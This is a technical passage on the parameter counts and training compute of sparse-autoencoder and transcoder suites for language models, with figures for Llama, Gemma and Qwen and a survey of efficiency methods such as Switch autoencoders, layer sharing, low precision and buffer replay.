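### Larger target models

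Sharkey and colleagues expected the cost of dictionaries to rise as target models grow, but were unsure whether it would rise faster or slower than model size. For parameters, the answer depends on how the required dictionary width *m* grows, because the overhead of one autoencoder per layer is proportional to *m*/*d*. The overhead rises if *m* grows faster than *d*, stays the same if they grow in proportion, and falls if *m* grows more slowly.

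The table gives the total parameter overhead for each of the three sizes of Llama 3, with one residual-stream autoencoder at every layer. The autoencoders' width starts at 131,072 for the smallest model.

| Assumption | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The width stays at 131,072 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| R stays at 32 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| The width grows in proportion to the model's parameters | 4.3 | 21 | 68 |

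With a fixed R, the overhead is nearly constant. It rises slightly with model size because larger models have somewhat fewer parameters per layer relative to *d*², and their token tables make up a smaller share of the total. In the last row, the largest model would need 6.6 million latents at each layer, and the full set of autoencoders would have 27 trillion parameters.

The last row is hypothetical but not absurd. The largest Llama 3 model has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its *d* is only four times as large. If the number of features depends on how much a model knows, and knowledge depends more on parameters than on *d*, then R would have to rise as models grow. The geometry allows this, because a space of *d* dimensions can hold many more than *d* nearly perpendicular directions.

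The required width should also rise because a larger model probably represents more rare concepts, and a dictionary that includes them all would need more latents. Templeton and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. With a *d* of 4,096, that dictionary would have 8.2 trillion parameters for a single layer, about 1,000 times as many as the whole of Llama 3.1 8B.

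The most direct evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK autoencoders on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. With 32 active latents per token, autoencoders for larger models needed more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Error also fell more slowly for larger models as latents were added, so the difference in the number of latents needed grows as the error target gets lower.

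This is evidence against the first row of the table, at least if the aim is to reconstruct every model equally well. We can't tell from it which of the other two rows is right, because Gao and colleagues give no exponent for the growth in required width, and without *d* for each model we can't tell whether R had to rise.

Keeping L0 at 32 may also have exaggerated the width that larger models need. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that splits the error into a part that shrinks as the dictionary widens and a part that does not. With 32 active latents, the first part is proportional to *m*^−0.16, so halving it takes a dictionary about 70 times as wide. With 128 active latents, the exponent is −0.22, and halving it takes one about 23 times as wide. If larger models have more features active on each token, allowing more active latents would partly make up for a narrower dictionary.

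Reconstruction error may also be the wrong standard, since extra latents can lower it without representing new features. On present evidence, it is reasonable to assume a roughly constant R when planning a suite, but a complete dictionary could well need R to rise with model size.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The rule of 12*d*² parameters per layer fails for mixture-of-experts models. These replace each MLP with many, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Developers can add experts, and therefore parameters, without lengthening the activation vector. An autoencoder on the residual stream stays the same size, so its overhead falls.

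In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team released autoencoders for both kinds of model. Qwen3-1.7B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters on every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them on each token. Both models have a *d* of 2,048. The table counts one residual-stream autoencoder per layer. It also includes a calculation for a hypothetical set of autoencoders for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active on each token), 61 layers and a *d* of 7,168.

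| Target model | Latents per layer | Autoencoder parameters | Relative to all model parameters | Relative to active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32,768 | 3.8 billion | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32,768 | 6.4 billion | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131,072 | 26 billion | 0.86 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 131,072 | 115 billion | 0.17 | 3.1 |

If the autoencoders have the same width at each layer, their parameter overhead relative to the model's total parameters is about ten times lower for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for Qwen3-1.7B, while their overhead relative to active parameters is nearly the same. Total parameters are the better comparison for memory, because a computer running the model usually has to hold all the experts, while active parameters are better for comparing the computation on each token.

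The low figures assume that a mixture-of-experts model doesn't need a wider dictionary than a dense model with the same *d*. That may be wrong, because the additional experts presumably store additional knowledge, some of which may appear in the residual stream as additional features. The Qwen Team kept R at 16 for all its dense models, but for the mixture-of-experts models it also released dictionaries with an R of 64 to capture finer detail. At that width, the autoencoders for Qwen3-30B-A3B are nearly as large as the model, though the team's choice doesn't prove that the extra width is necessary.

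### Transcoders that span layers

A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. If both have *d* dimensions, the transcoder has as many parameters as an autoencoder of the same width. A skip transcoder also has a matrix that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix adds *d*² parameters, a small number compared with the 2R*d*² in the encoder and decoder.

Cross-layer transcoders are much larger. Anthropic researchers introduced them because a model may spread one feature over several layers, in which case separate transcoders represent it repeatedly. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the input of one layer's MLP and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate direction for each output.

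Suppose every layer has *m* latents. Each latent in the first of L layers needs L output directions, each latent in the second needs L − 1, and so on down to one in the last. Adding the encoders gives

mdL + md(L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = mdL(L + 3)/2

L separate transcoders have 2*md*L parameters, so the cross-layer version is (L + 3)/4 times as large. For Llama 3.1 8B with 32,768 latents per layer, the total rises from 8.6 billion to 75 billion, more than nine times the model's own parameter count. In a model with twice as many layers and the same *d*, it would be 288 billion. The total grows with the square of depth if the number of latents per layer is fixed. If researchers instead fixed the total number of latents and divided them among the layers, the parameter count would grow only in proportion to depth.

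McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, ran into this growth when they trained cross-layer transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 family. They used the fact that most latents are inactive to make computation grow roughly in proportion to depth. This didn't reduce the number of parameters, so they had to split the decoder weights across many devices. They released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

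For every model size, they also trained a crosscoder, which reconstructs activations from several layers at once. They limited it to four layers, which keeps its size manageable but leaves out most of the model. In their version, each latent reads one of the four layers and reconstructs that layer and any later ones among the four. With equal numbers of latents at each layer, this crosscoder has 1.75 times as many parameters as four separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents.

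### Released suites

Public suites show the widths and sites at which research teams have chosen to train autoencoders. Each row in the table below counts one set of autoencoders at a single width, with one autoencoder for every site and layer the set covers. The full suites are larger because most include several widths and sparsity levels.

| Suite and target model | Coverage | Latents | Parameters | Relative to the model |
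|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | three per layer | 131,072 | about 120 billion | 13 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | three per layer | 131,072 | 103 billion | 13 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, Qwen3-1.7B | three per layer | 65,536 | 23 billion | 13 |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 27B | one per layer | 262,144 | 175 billion | 6.5 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B | one per layer | 65,536 | 19 billion | 2.4 |
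| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5-27B | one per layer | 81,920 | 54 billion | 2.0 |

The dense models in *Qwen-Scope* come close to a test of the fixed-R case. Across five models from 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, the overhead of one set stays between 1.6 and 2.4, with no steady trend with size. It varies mostly because some models have more layers for their size than others. All the sets read only the residual stream, and the Qwen Team trained two for each dense model, one with 50 active latents and one with 100. The whole suite, including the sets for mixture-of-experts models, has about 250 billion parameters.

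Sharkey and colleagues cautioned that the relative cost was unclear because nobody had publicly applied dictionaries to every part of a model. *Llama Scope* comes close to doing so, which at least indicates how many parameters are needed. He, Shu and colleagues covered the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at all 32 layers, and added a transcoder for each MLP. The suite has two widths at each of these 128 positions, making 256 dictionaries with 172 billion parameters in total, about 21 times as many as the model. Using only one width at each position would take at most 137 billion parameters, 17 times as many as the model.

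Lieberum and colleagues put the total for *Gemma Scope* at hundreds of billions of parameters. Its main release has more than 400 autoencoders, counting each combination of model, site, layer and width once. Together they have more than 30 million latents, many of which probably duplicate one another across layers and widths. The team released over 2,000 autoencoders in all, counting versions with different levels of sparsity separately.

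Training the suite took more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. It also took about 20 pebibytes of disk space for activations (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 million gigabytes), because the vectors are large. For one site at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion vectors of 3,584 numbers take up about 100 tebibytes at 4 bytes per number. The autoencoder trained on those vectors, with 131,072 latents, takes up less than 4 gigabytes at the same precision.

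A team could avoid this storage by rerunning the target model whenever it needed activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more. Storage made sense because they expected to train many autoencoders on the same data. It also required fast disks, since a 131,072-latent autoencoder running on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 vectors in 45 milliseconds, which meant reading more than a gibibyte of activations per second.

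For *Gemma Scope 2*, published on 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind reported training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much data as for the first suite. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have about 44 billion parameters in total, or 89 billion counting the pretrained and chat versions separately. Even on the larger count, the reported total is at least 11 times the size of the models.

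The true total may be well above a trillion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the team, lists two widths and two levels of sparsity for each of three sites at every layer, plus transcoders with and without the direct connection, which makes 20 dictionaries per layer. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a *d* of 5,376. If the release is as complete as the list suggests, the dictionaries for the pretrained version of this model alone have roughly 1.8 trillion parameters.

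Few users would need all of them. The post recommends residual-stream autoencoders with 262,144 latents to most people looking for features linked to a behaviour. For tracing how latents affect one another across layers, it suggests transcoders with 16,384 latents, because wider ones can make the computation very large. For Gemma 3 27B, one transcoder of that width per layer adds up to about 11 billion parameters, 0.4 times as many as the model has. The team offered the same two widths at every layer of all five model sizes, so R falls as the models grow. This keeps the suite practical for the largest model but, based on Gao and colleagues' results, probably also makes reconstructions less accurate for larger models.

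Smaller groups have to leave out more layers, sites and dictionary sizes. He, Wang and colleagues trained their *Qwen3-Instruct SAE* suite on 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs, with 5 to 9 billion tokens for each target model. For Qwen3-1.7B they covered three sites at every layer with dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 latents, and for Qwen3-4B they used only the smaller size. For Qwen3-8B they have so far released autoencoders only for the residual stream at the first nine of 36 layers. This partial set has 4.8 billion parameters, 60% as many as Qwen3-8B itself.

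## What training costs and how it is reduced

A set of autoencoders can have several times as many parameters as its target model and still take a small fraction of the compute used to train that model, because the autoencoders are trained on far fewer tokens. The number of parameters determines how much memory the autoencoders take up.

### Compute per token

Training a neural network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to compute the output and four to calculate how each weight should change. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to an autoencoder's 2*md* parameters, which gives 12*md* operations per token.

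Training an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, where *d* is 4,096, takes 6.4 billion operations per token. Training one for each of the 32 layers takes 206 billion, more than four times the 48 billion needed to train the model itself. The autoencoders' total parameter count exceeds the model's by the same ratio, because training takes six operations per parameter in both cases.

Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Training the 32 autoencoders on 8 billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.2% as many. Running the model to produce the activations adds 16 billion operations per token, which increases the total for the autoencoders by about 8%.

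So at this width, Conjecture's early worry that the method might need more compute than training the target model was unfounded, but it looks more reasonable for a complete dictionary. Training a dictionary with a billion latents for a single layer on the same 8 billion tokens would take more than half of the model's pretraining compute. The dictionary would probably need many more tokens than that, because a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would turn up only about eight times in the data.

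Using the autoencoders also takes a lot of computation, because the encoder has to compute every latent's pre-activation to find out which latents are active. This takes 2*md* operations per token for each layer. For all 32 layers, that is 34 billion operations per token, about twice the 16 billion of the model's own forward pass. Monitoring every layer on all of a model's traffic would therefore roughly triple the computation, while reading a single layer would add about 7%. The decoder adds very little by comparison, because it only handles the active latents.

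### Scaling laws

With a fixed amount of compute, researchers can train a wider dictionary or train a narrower one on more tokens. Templeton and colleagues studied this choice before training their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. They treated compute as proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, tried many combinations of the two, and recorded the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

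The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase reduced it by about the same factor. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Equal growth would have meant 3.2 times as many of each for ten times the compute, so the best split used slightly more latents and slightly fewer steps than that. Templeton and colleagues caution that the trend may change with more compute, and they call the training loss an imperfect proxy for quality. The dictionary whose training length they chose this way ended up with 65% dead latents, so a low loss doesn't mean that a dictionary uses its width well.

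Gao and colleagues ran a similar analysis on GPT-4, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They also found a power law between compute and error, although the smallest autoencoders did not fit it. But they doubted that minimising error for a given amount of compute is the right goal, because a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily and researchers are interested in the latents rather than the reconstructions.

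They therefore also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as *m*^0.65. Compute per token is proportional to *m*, so total compute grows as *m*^1.65. Doubling the width takes about 3 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about 45 times. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend has to break eventually, because the number of tokens grows more slowly than the number of latents. If L0 stays the same, the average latent in a dictionary ten times as wide gets less than half as many training examples.

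The formula they fitted to these GPT-4 autoencoders, with *m* latents of which *k* are active on each token, is:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *m* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *m*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The error here is one minus the explained variance. Only the first term of the formula depends on width, and the second is the irreducible error. The table gives the formula's values for two widths.

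| Active latents | Width | Error that width can reduce | Irreducible error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 131,072 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 16.8 million | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Making the dictionary 128 times as wide lowers the error by 0.11 or 0.12, but takes about 3,000 times as much compute, judging by the trend in training tokens. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 in the narrower dictionary achieves about two-thirds of that improvement with almost no extra compute, but each token then has four times as many latents to interpret. Even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave about a fifth of the variance unexplained.

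The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of that size on 40 billion tokens, but did not have enough compute to continue until the error stopped falling. The 12*md* rule implies that this run took about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1% of the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1 8B, for every 1,000 numbers in GPT-4's activation vector.

### Skipping the inactive latents

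The 12*md* operations in a training step come from six matrix multiplications of 2*md* operations each. One runs the encoder and another runs the decoder. The other four compute how the loss changes with the encoder weights, the decoder weights, the latents' activities and the constant vector that the encoder subtracts from its input. In a TopK autoencoder, only a few latents are active on each token, and the inactive ones contribute nothing to five of these multiplications.

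Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs (kernels) that skip the inactive latents. Only the encoder still processes the whole dictionary, so the kernels can reduce computation by nearly a factor of six. For the Llama 3.1 8B example, they would reduce it from 206 billion operations per token to about 34 billion, which is less than training the model itself takes. The skipped terms are all zero, so the resulting autoencoder is the same. At the largest sizes, a simple implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

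Memory is still a problem because the encoder computes a pre-activation for every latent on every token. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" uses batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments. With a dictionary of 16.8 million latents, each batch produces 2.2 trillion pre-activations. The paper reports splitting that dictionary into 512 parts for training.

Later kernels have brought smaller gains. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a decoder kernel that also computes the reconstruction error, which makes each step 5% faster with the same peak memory. A second version trains one autoencoder to work at several sparsity levels by including the error at each level in the loss, and is still 4% faster than OpenAI's kernel. This could reduce the number of autoencoders in a suite that would otherwise need a separate one for each level.

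BatchTopK also has to find the largest values among the 100 million to 1 billion pre-activations in a batch, which is slow. *Prof-K* (2026) presents an exact method that reads these values only once, while standard methods read them several times. In its tests, switching to this method left the training results virtually identical.

### Switch autoencoders

Sparse kernels do not reduce the encoder's 2*md* operations, but Mudide and colleagues reduce them by dividing the dictionary into N smaller autoencoders, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each activation vector, and only the expert with the highest score processes that vector. If the total number of latents stays the same, the compute per token falls by a factor of almost N.

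The router's choice of expert isn't differentiable, so Mudide and colleagues train the router by multiplying the expert's output by the probability the router gave it, which is differentiable. They also add a loss term that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly among the experts.

Switch autoencoders, which divide their latents among experts, were tested on GPT-2 Small with about 820 million tokens and compared with an ordinary TopK autoencoder of 24,576 latents. When each expert had 24,576 latents, which kept the compute per token about the same, the Switch autoencoders had lower error at every sparsity. With eight experts, though, this takes 196,608 latents and eight times the parameters. When 24,576 latents were divided among 16 to 128 experts, compute fell by a factor of up to 128, and the error was slightly higher than TopK's but mostly lower than that of the ReLU and Gated designs.

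The Switch version needs more latents to reach the same error because a feature that occurs with topics belonging to different experts needs a separate latent in each expert. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch latents had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.9), while the TopK autoencoders had none. Mudide and colleagues found that the gap narrows as dictionaries grow, and they expect it to matter little in the largest ones.

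The drop in quality depends on which part of the model the autoencoder reads. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, loss recovered on the residual stream was 99.3% for an autoencoder with eight experts and 99.4% for a TopK autoencoder of the same width. The gap was larger for the MLP output (80.1% compared with 86.8%) and the attention output (84.8% compared with 93.8%). A suite that covers all three sites would therefore benefit less from experts than one that covers only the residual stream.

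*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) attributes much of the duplication to activating only one expert per token. Its design activates two or more and selects the strongest latents from their combined set. Each additional active expert requires its own encoder computation, which reduces the compute saving.

### Factorised encoders

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) introduces KronSAE, which reduces the encoder's work by building latents from many small groups of shared detectors. In a group with four detectors of one kind and four of another, each of the 16 possible pairs forms a latent, so the encoder computes eight values instead of the usual 16. A latent can be active only if both of its detectors are positive, and its activity is then the square root of their product.

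One detector in the Gemma 2 2B autoencoder responds to the suffix "-like", words for regions, and spiritual concepts. Combined with a detector for directions and places, it forms a latent for geographical directions. Detectors may therefore be polysemantic even when the latents they form are readable.

In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, some configurations cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while lowering explained variance by less than 1%. Latents also scored at least as well on automated interpretability once each group had two or more detectors of both kinds, and feature absorption tended to decrease. The design worked less well with JumpReLU, lowering explained variance from 0.813 to 0.790 at an L0 of 32.

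The decoder stays the same size because each latent still has its own decoder direction. Halving the encoder therefore removes only a quarter of the autoencoder's parameters, and factorising the encoder alone can't remove more than half of them.

Some researchers use an encoder that takes more compute to get better latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the single encoder step with a repeated search for the best combination of latents for each activation vector. The search takes up about 69% of the compute in a training step, but dictionaries trained from different seeds match much more closely.

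### One autoencoder for several layers

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activation vectors. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) measured the angles between activations at different layers, grouped the most similar layers, and trained one autoencoder per group. They trained each autoencoder on the same number of tokens as a single-layer autoencoder, drawing each activation from a random layer in the group.

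| Target model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% |

Grouping cuts the number of autoencoder parameters by roughly 50% to 63%. Compute falls by less, because the target model still has to produce activations. Unexplained variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Grouping works better than making every autoencoder narrower. With the same training compute on Pythia-1B, reconstructions from grouped autoencoders raised the model's loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for narrower autoencoders at every layer. One autoencoder for all the layers gave the worst reconstructions.

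Sharing also reduces the number of latents to label, and automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars. Ghilardi and colleagues found interpretability scores close to those of ordinary autoencoders, though they sampled only 64 latents from each autoencoder. They tested only Pythia models, and larger models might need proportionally more or fewer groups. Sharing does not reduce the compute needed to use the autoencoders after training, because a shared encoder still has to run separately at every layer.

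### Reusing an existing autoencoder

A team can also start from an existing autoencoder. Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on one layer transferred to both earlier and later layers, though its reconstructions were worse for more distant layers. They also cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 work on the instruction-tuned versions. When this works, the team can use one set of autoencoders for both models instead of training a second. It can fail if fine-tuning has changed the model's weights a lot.

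Moving an autoencoder to a different model requires converting between the two models' activation vectors, which may differ in length. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a matrix and an offset that convert one model's residual stream into an approximation of another's. They used these to convert the weights of a small model's autoencoder, then continued training it on a larger model. This reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's autoencoder by up to 50%. The finished autoencoder is no smaller than one trained from scratch, and it must learn any features that the small model lacks during the continued training.

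### Dictionaries for one domain

A researcher studying only how a model handles one subject does not need latents for everything else. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on a single domain with the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The specialised autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every L0 tested. A specialised dictionary could therefore probably be narrower for the same quality, reducing compute and parameters. It would be of little use for studying behaviour outside its domain, including unexpected behaviour.

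Another option is to adapt a general dictionary to a new domain. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) keeps the general autoencoder fixed and trains a second, smaller one to reconstruct what the first misses in that domain. On a dataset of United Nations debates, this gave the best balance between performance on the debates and on general text. Retraining the whole autoencoder on the debates let it explain a lot of their variance but largely ruined its performance on general text. The second autoencoder adds parameters, but far fewer than a new general dictionary would.

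### Lower numerical precision

Training an autoencoder takes much more memory than using the finished one. Each parameter has a gradient, and Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for it. Together with the parameter itself, that makes four 32-bit numbers, or 16 bytes. A dictionary with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters, so training it takes about 77 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU, before counting activations.

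*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports tests of eleven ways to store these numbers with fewer bits. Most of the tests used autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B over 500 million tokens. Storing the weights in 16 bits had almost no effect on quality, and the same was true of 8-bit matrix multiplications. In an autoencoder with 262,144 latents, combining 16-bit weights with 8-bit running averages cut memory from 49.6 to 22.5 gibibytes and made each training step 1.4 times as fast.

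The 8-bit averages caused no apparent harm on a standard benchmark of 113 probing tasks, but they made reconstruction error 23 times worse on the tokens that start a sequence, whose activation vectors are unusually long. Goodfire had left these tokens out of training, so the test measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs inputs unlike its training data. Many teams discard such tokens, but other unusually long activation vectors could cause the same problem.

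Stochastic rounding removed most of this error. It rounds a number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely, so small updates are preserved on average instead of always rounding to zero. With it, the error on these tokens was only about twice that of full precision, and each step took 1.6% longer.

Low precision also caused problems for an autoencoder with learned thresholds, like JumpReLU. With identical settings, L0 was 17 at full precision and 70 with 8-bit averages, because the updates to the thresholds were so small that they were lost to rounding. Keeping only the thresholds' averages at full precision mostly fixed this, though Goodfire tested the fix with only one seed.

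Recomputing the widest intermediate results instead of storing them halves memory use again but makes each step 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. With both methods, Goodfire fit a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents and Gemma 2 2B in the memory of one H100. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. Goodfire ran only 200 steps at that width, which is enough to show that the training fits in memory but not that the resulting latents would be good.

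### Replaying a fixed buffer

Activations can take up far more disk space than the autoencoders trained on them. Those for *Gemma Scope* took up 20 pebibytes. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) asked whether an autoencoder needs a fresh activation vector at every step. They stored a smaller set of vectors, called a buffer, and trained on it repeatedly instead of storing a vector for every training token.

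Their main experiment used layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of 32 active latents. They combined four widths with training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. For each combination they tried eight buffer sizes, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it, for a total of 96 runs. Runs with the same budget had the same number of training steps, so only the variety of the data changed.

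Very small buffers lowered explained variance. With 16,000 latents and a budget of 128 million tokens, it was 0.580 with a buffer of 1 million activations and 0.639 with fresh data throughout. Explained variance rose quickly as buffers grew, then levelled off. The table gives the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance at the largest budget.

| Latents | Best explained variance | Buffer needed | Buffer storage | Reduction |
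|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 times |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 tebibytes. Each doubling of the width doubled the buffer needed but raised explained variance by only 0.017 to 0.028. Across all widths and budgets, storage fell by a factor of 8 to 64.

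Koriagin and colleagues summarised the 96 runs in a formula:

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 *m*^−0.486 − 0.440 *N*_eff^−0.477

The first penalty is for a dictionary that is too narrow, and the second is for too little data. *N*_eff is the number of fresh activations that would be as useful as the replayed buffer. For a buffer of *U* activations and a total of *N* training tokens, each activation has *r* = *N*/*U* − 1 repeats, and

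*N*_eff = *U* [1 + *r** (1 − e^(−*r*/*r**))], where *r** = 103.3 *m*^−0.526

The constants match the measurements when *m* is in thousands of latents and *N* and *U* are in millions. *r** sets how quickly repetition becomes less useful, and is about 24 for the narrowest dictionary and 8 for the widest. For the widest, using a buffer of 160 million activations eight times is equivalent to training on about 910 million fresh ones. The formula predicts that this lowers explained variance by only 0.003 compared with 1.28 billion fresh activations. For that dictionary, reusing a buffer can never be equivalent to training on more than about nine times as many fresh activations as the buffer holds.

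The formula's typical error is 0.005. Koriagin and colleagues tested it by fitting it to only the smallest and largest budgets, and it predicted the middle budget well. When they fitted it to the three narrower dictionaries, it predicted the widest dictionary well at the largest budget but less well at the smaller budgets, where that dictionary had not trained for long enough. The ceiling of 0.760 applies only to this layer and this level of sparsity.

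Explained variance levelled off in the same way at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, and with TopK and JumpReLU. Mathematical text needed a buffer twice as large as Python code or ordinary web text. Halving the accepted loss to 0.0025 also doubled the necessary buffer in several cases. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In the table, the buffer needed is always about 1,200 activations per latent. If that ratio also held for *Gemma Scope*, 160 million activations would be enough for a dictionary with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, and storage for one site would fall from about 100 tebibytes to 2. Very wide dictionaries would benefit much less. Gao and colleagues used only about 2,400 tokens per latent for their 16-million-latent dictionary, so replay would cut their storage by about half. This extrapolates far beyond the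 widths that Koriagin and colleagues tested.

An autoencoder trained with replay also cannot learn a feature that is missing from the buffer. A feature that occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens is absent from *U* independent activations with probability (1 − *p*)^*U*. For a feature that occurs once in 12 million tokens, a buffer of 20 million activations would miss it about 19% of the time and otherwise contain only a few examples. A feature this rare has almost no effect on explained variance, so the method for choosing the buffer would not detect its absence.

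Koriagin and colleagues checked other measures at the middle budget. Automated interpretability stayed high and probing accuracy hardly changed, but absorption did not consistently improve with larger buffers. They did not check whether a replayed buffer leads to the same latents as fresh data. There is reason to doubt that it does, because Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction settles long before individual latents do.

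How much compute replay saves depends on how many autoencoders share the activations. If replay cuts the number of activations the model must generate by a factor of eight, total compute for a single autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B would fall by a factor of about 2.7, because running the model takes more compute than training the autoencoder. With one autoencoder at every layer, total compute would fall by only about 6%. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

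### Effect on parameter overhead

Most of these methods reduce the compute needed for training without making the autoencoders smaller. The table shows their estimated effect on training one residual-stream autoencoder with 131,072 latents for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates are based on the assumption that each method would work as well there as in the smaller models where researchers tested it.

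| Method | Parameters relative to the model | Encoder compute relative to the model's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoders | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Sparse kernels, low precision or replay | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Switch, eight experts, same total width | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Switch, eight experts, each at full width | 34 | 2.1 |
| Factorised encoder, half the usual size | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Three autoencoders for every eight layers | 1.6 | 2.1 |

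Low precision reduces the memory each parameter takes up, and a transferred autoencoder adds no parameters if it works on a second model unchanged. Otherwise, reducing the overhead requires autoencoders that are fewer, narrower or built from shared parts. Of the methods in the table, sharing across layers saves the most, but the autoencoders still have more parameters than the model.

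## What the features capture and what they are good for

Dictionaries this large are worth training only if they capture most of what the target model represents, or if their latents let researchers do something that simpler methods cannot. The evidence on both points became much less favourable in 2025. Researchers have since found faults in some of the tests behind that evidence.

### Replacing activations with reconstructions

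Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents. This raised GPT-4's prediction loss to that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same autoencoder's loss recovered score of 98.2% seems nearly perfect only because the score's baseline is a residual stream set to zero.

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and zeroing the stream reduces it to a uniform guess among 100,000 tokens, for a loss of 11.5. A score of 98.2% then means the reconstructions raise the loss by 1.8% of the 9.5 difference, or 0.17. The model becomes as uncertain as if it had 19% more equally likely options for each token. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a rise of that size can cancel the gains from a large part of the training compute. Scores are also hard to compare across sites. Bricken and colleagues'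 94.5% was for an MLP layer, and zeroing one layer's output raises the loss far less than zeroing the whole stream.

The compute comparison is more informative, but it is an average over ordinary text and doesn't show which abilities get worse. It also covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at every layer would probably degrade the model more.

### What the reconstructions leave out

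If the missing part consisted only of rare features that the dictionary had no room for, widening the dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by studying the error vector, x − x̂, for public autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted one linear formula to predict the error's squared length from the activation vector x and another to predict the error vector itself, using 150,000 activation vectors for fitting and another 97,000 for testing.

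The first formula explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size, depending on the layer and the autoencoder. The second explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, and typically about half. The autoencoders were therefore failing in a consistent way. Engels and colleagues infer that the autoencoders mostly miss some large subspaces of the activations. They also checked that shrinkage does not explain the result.

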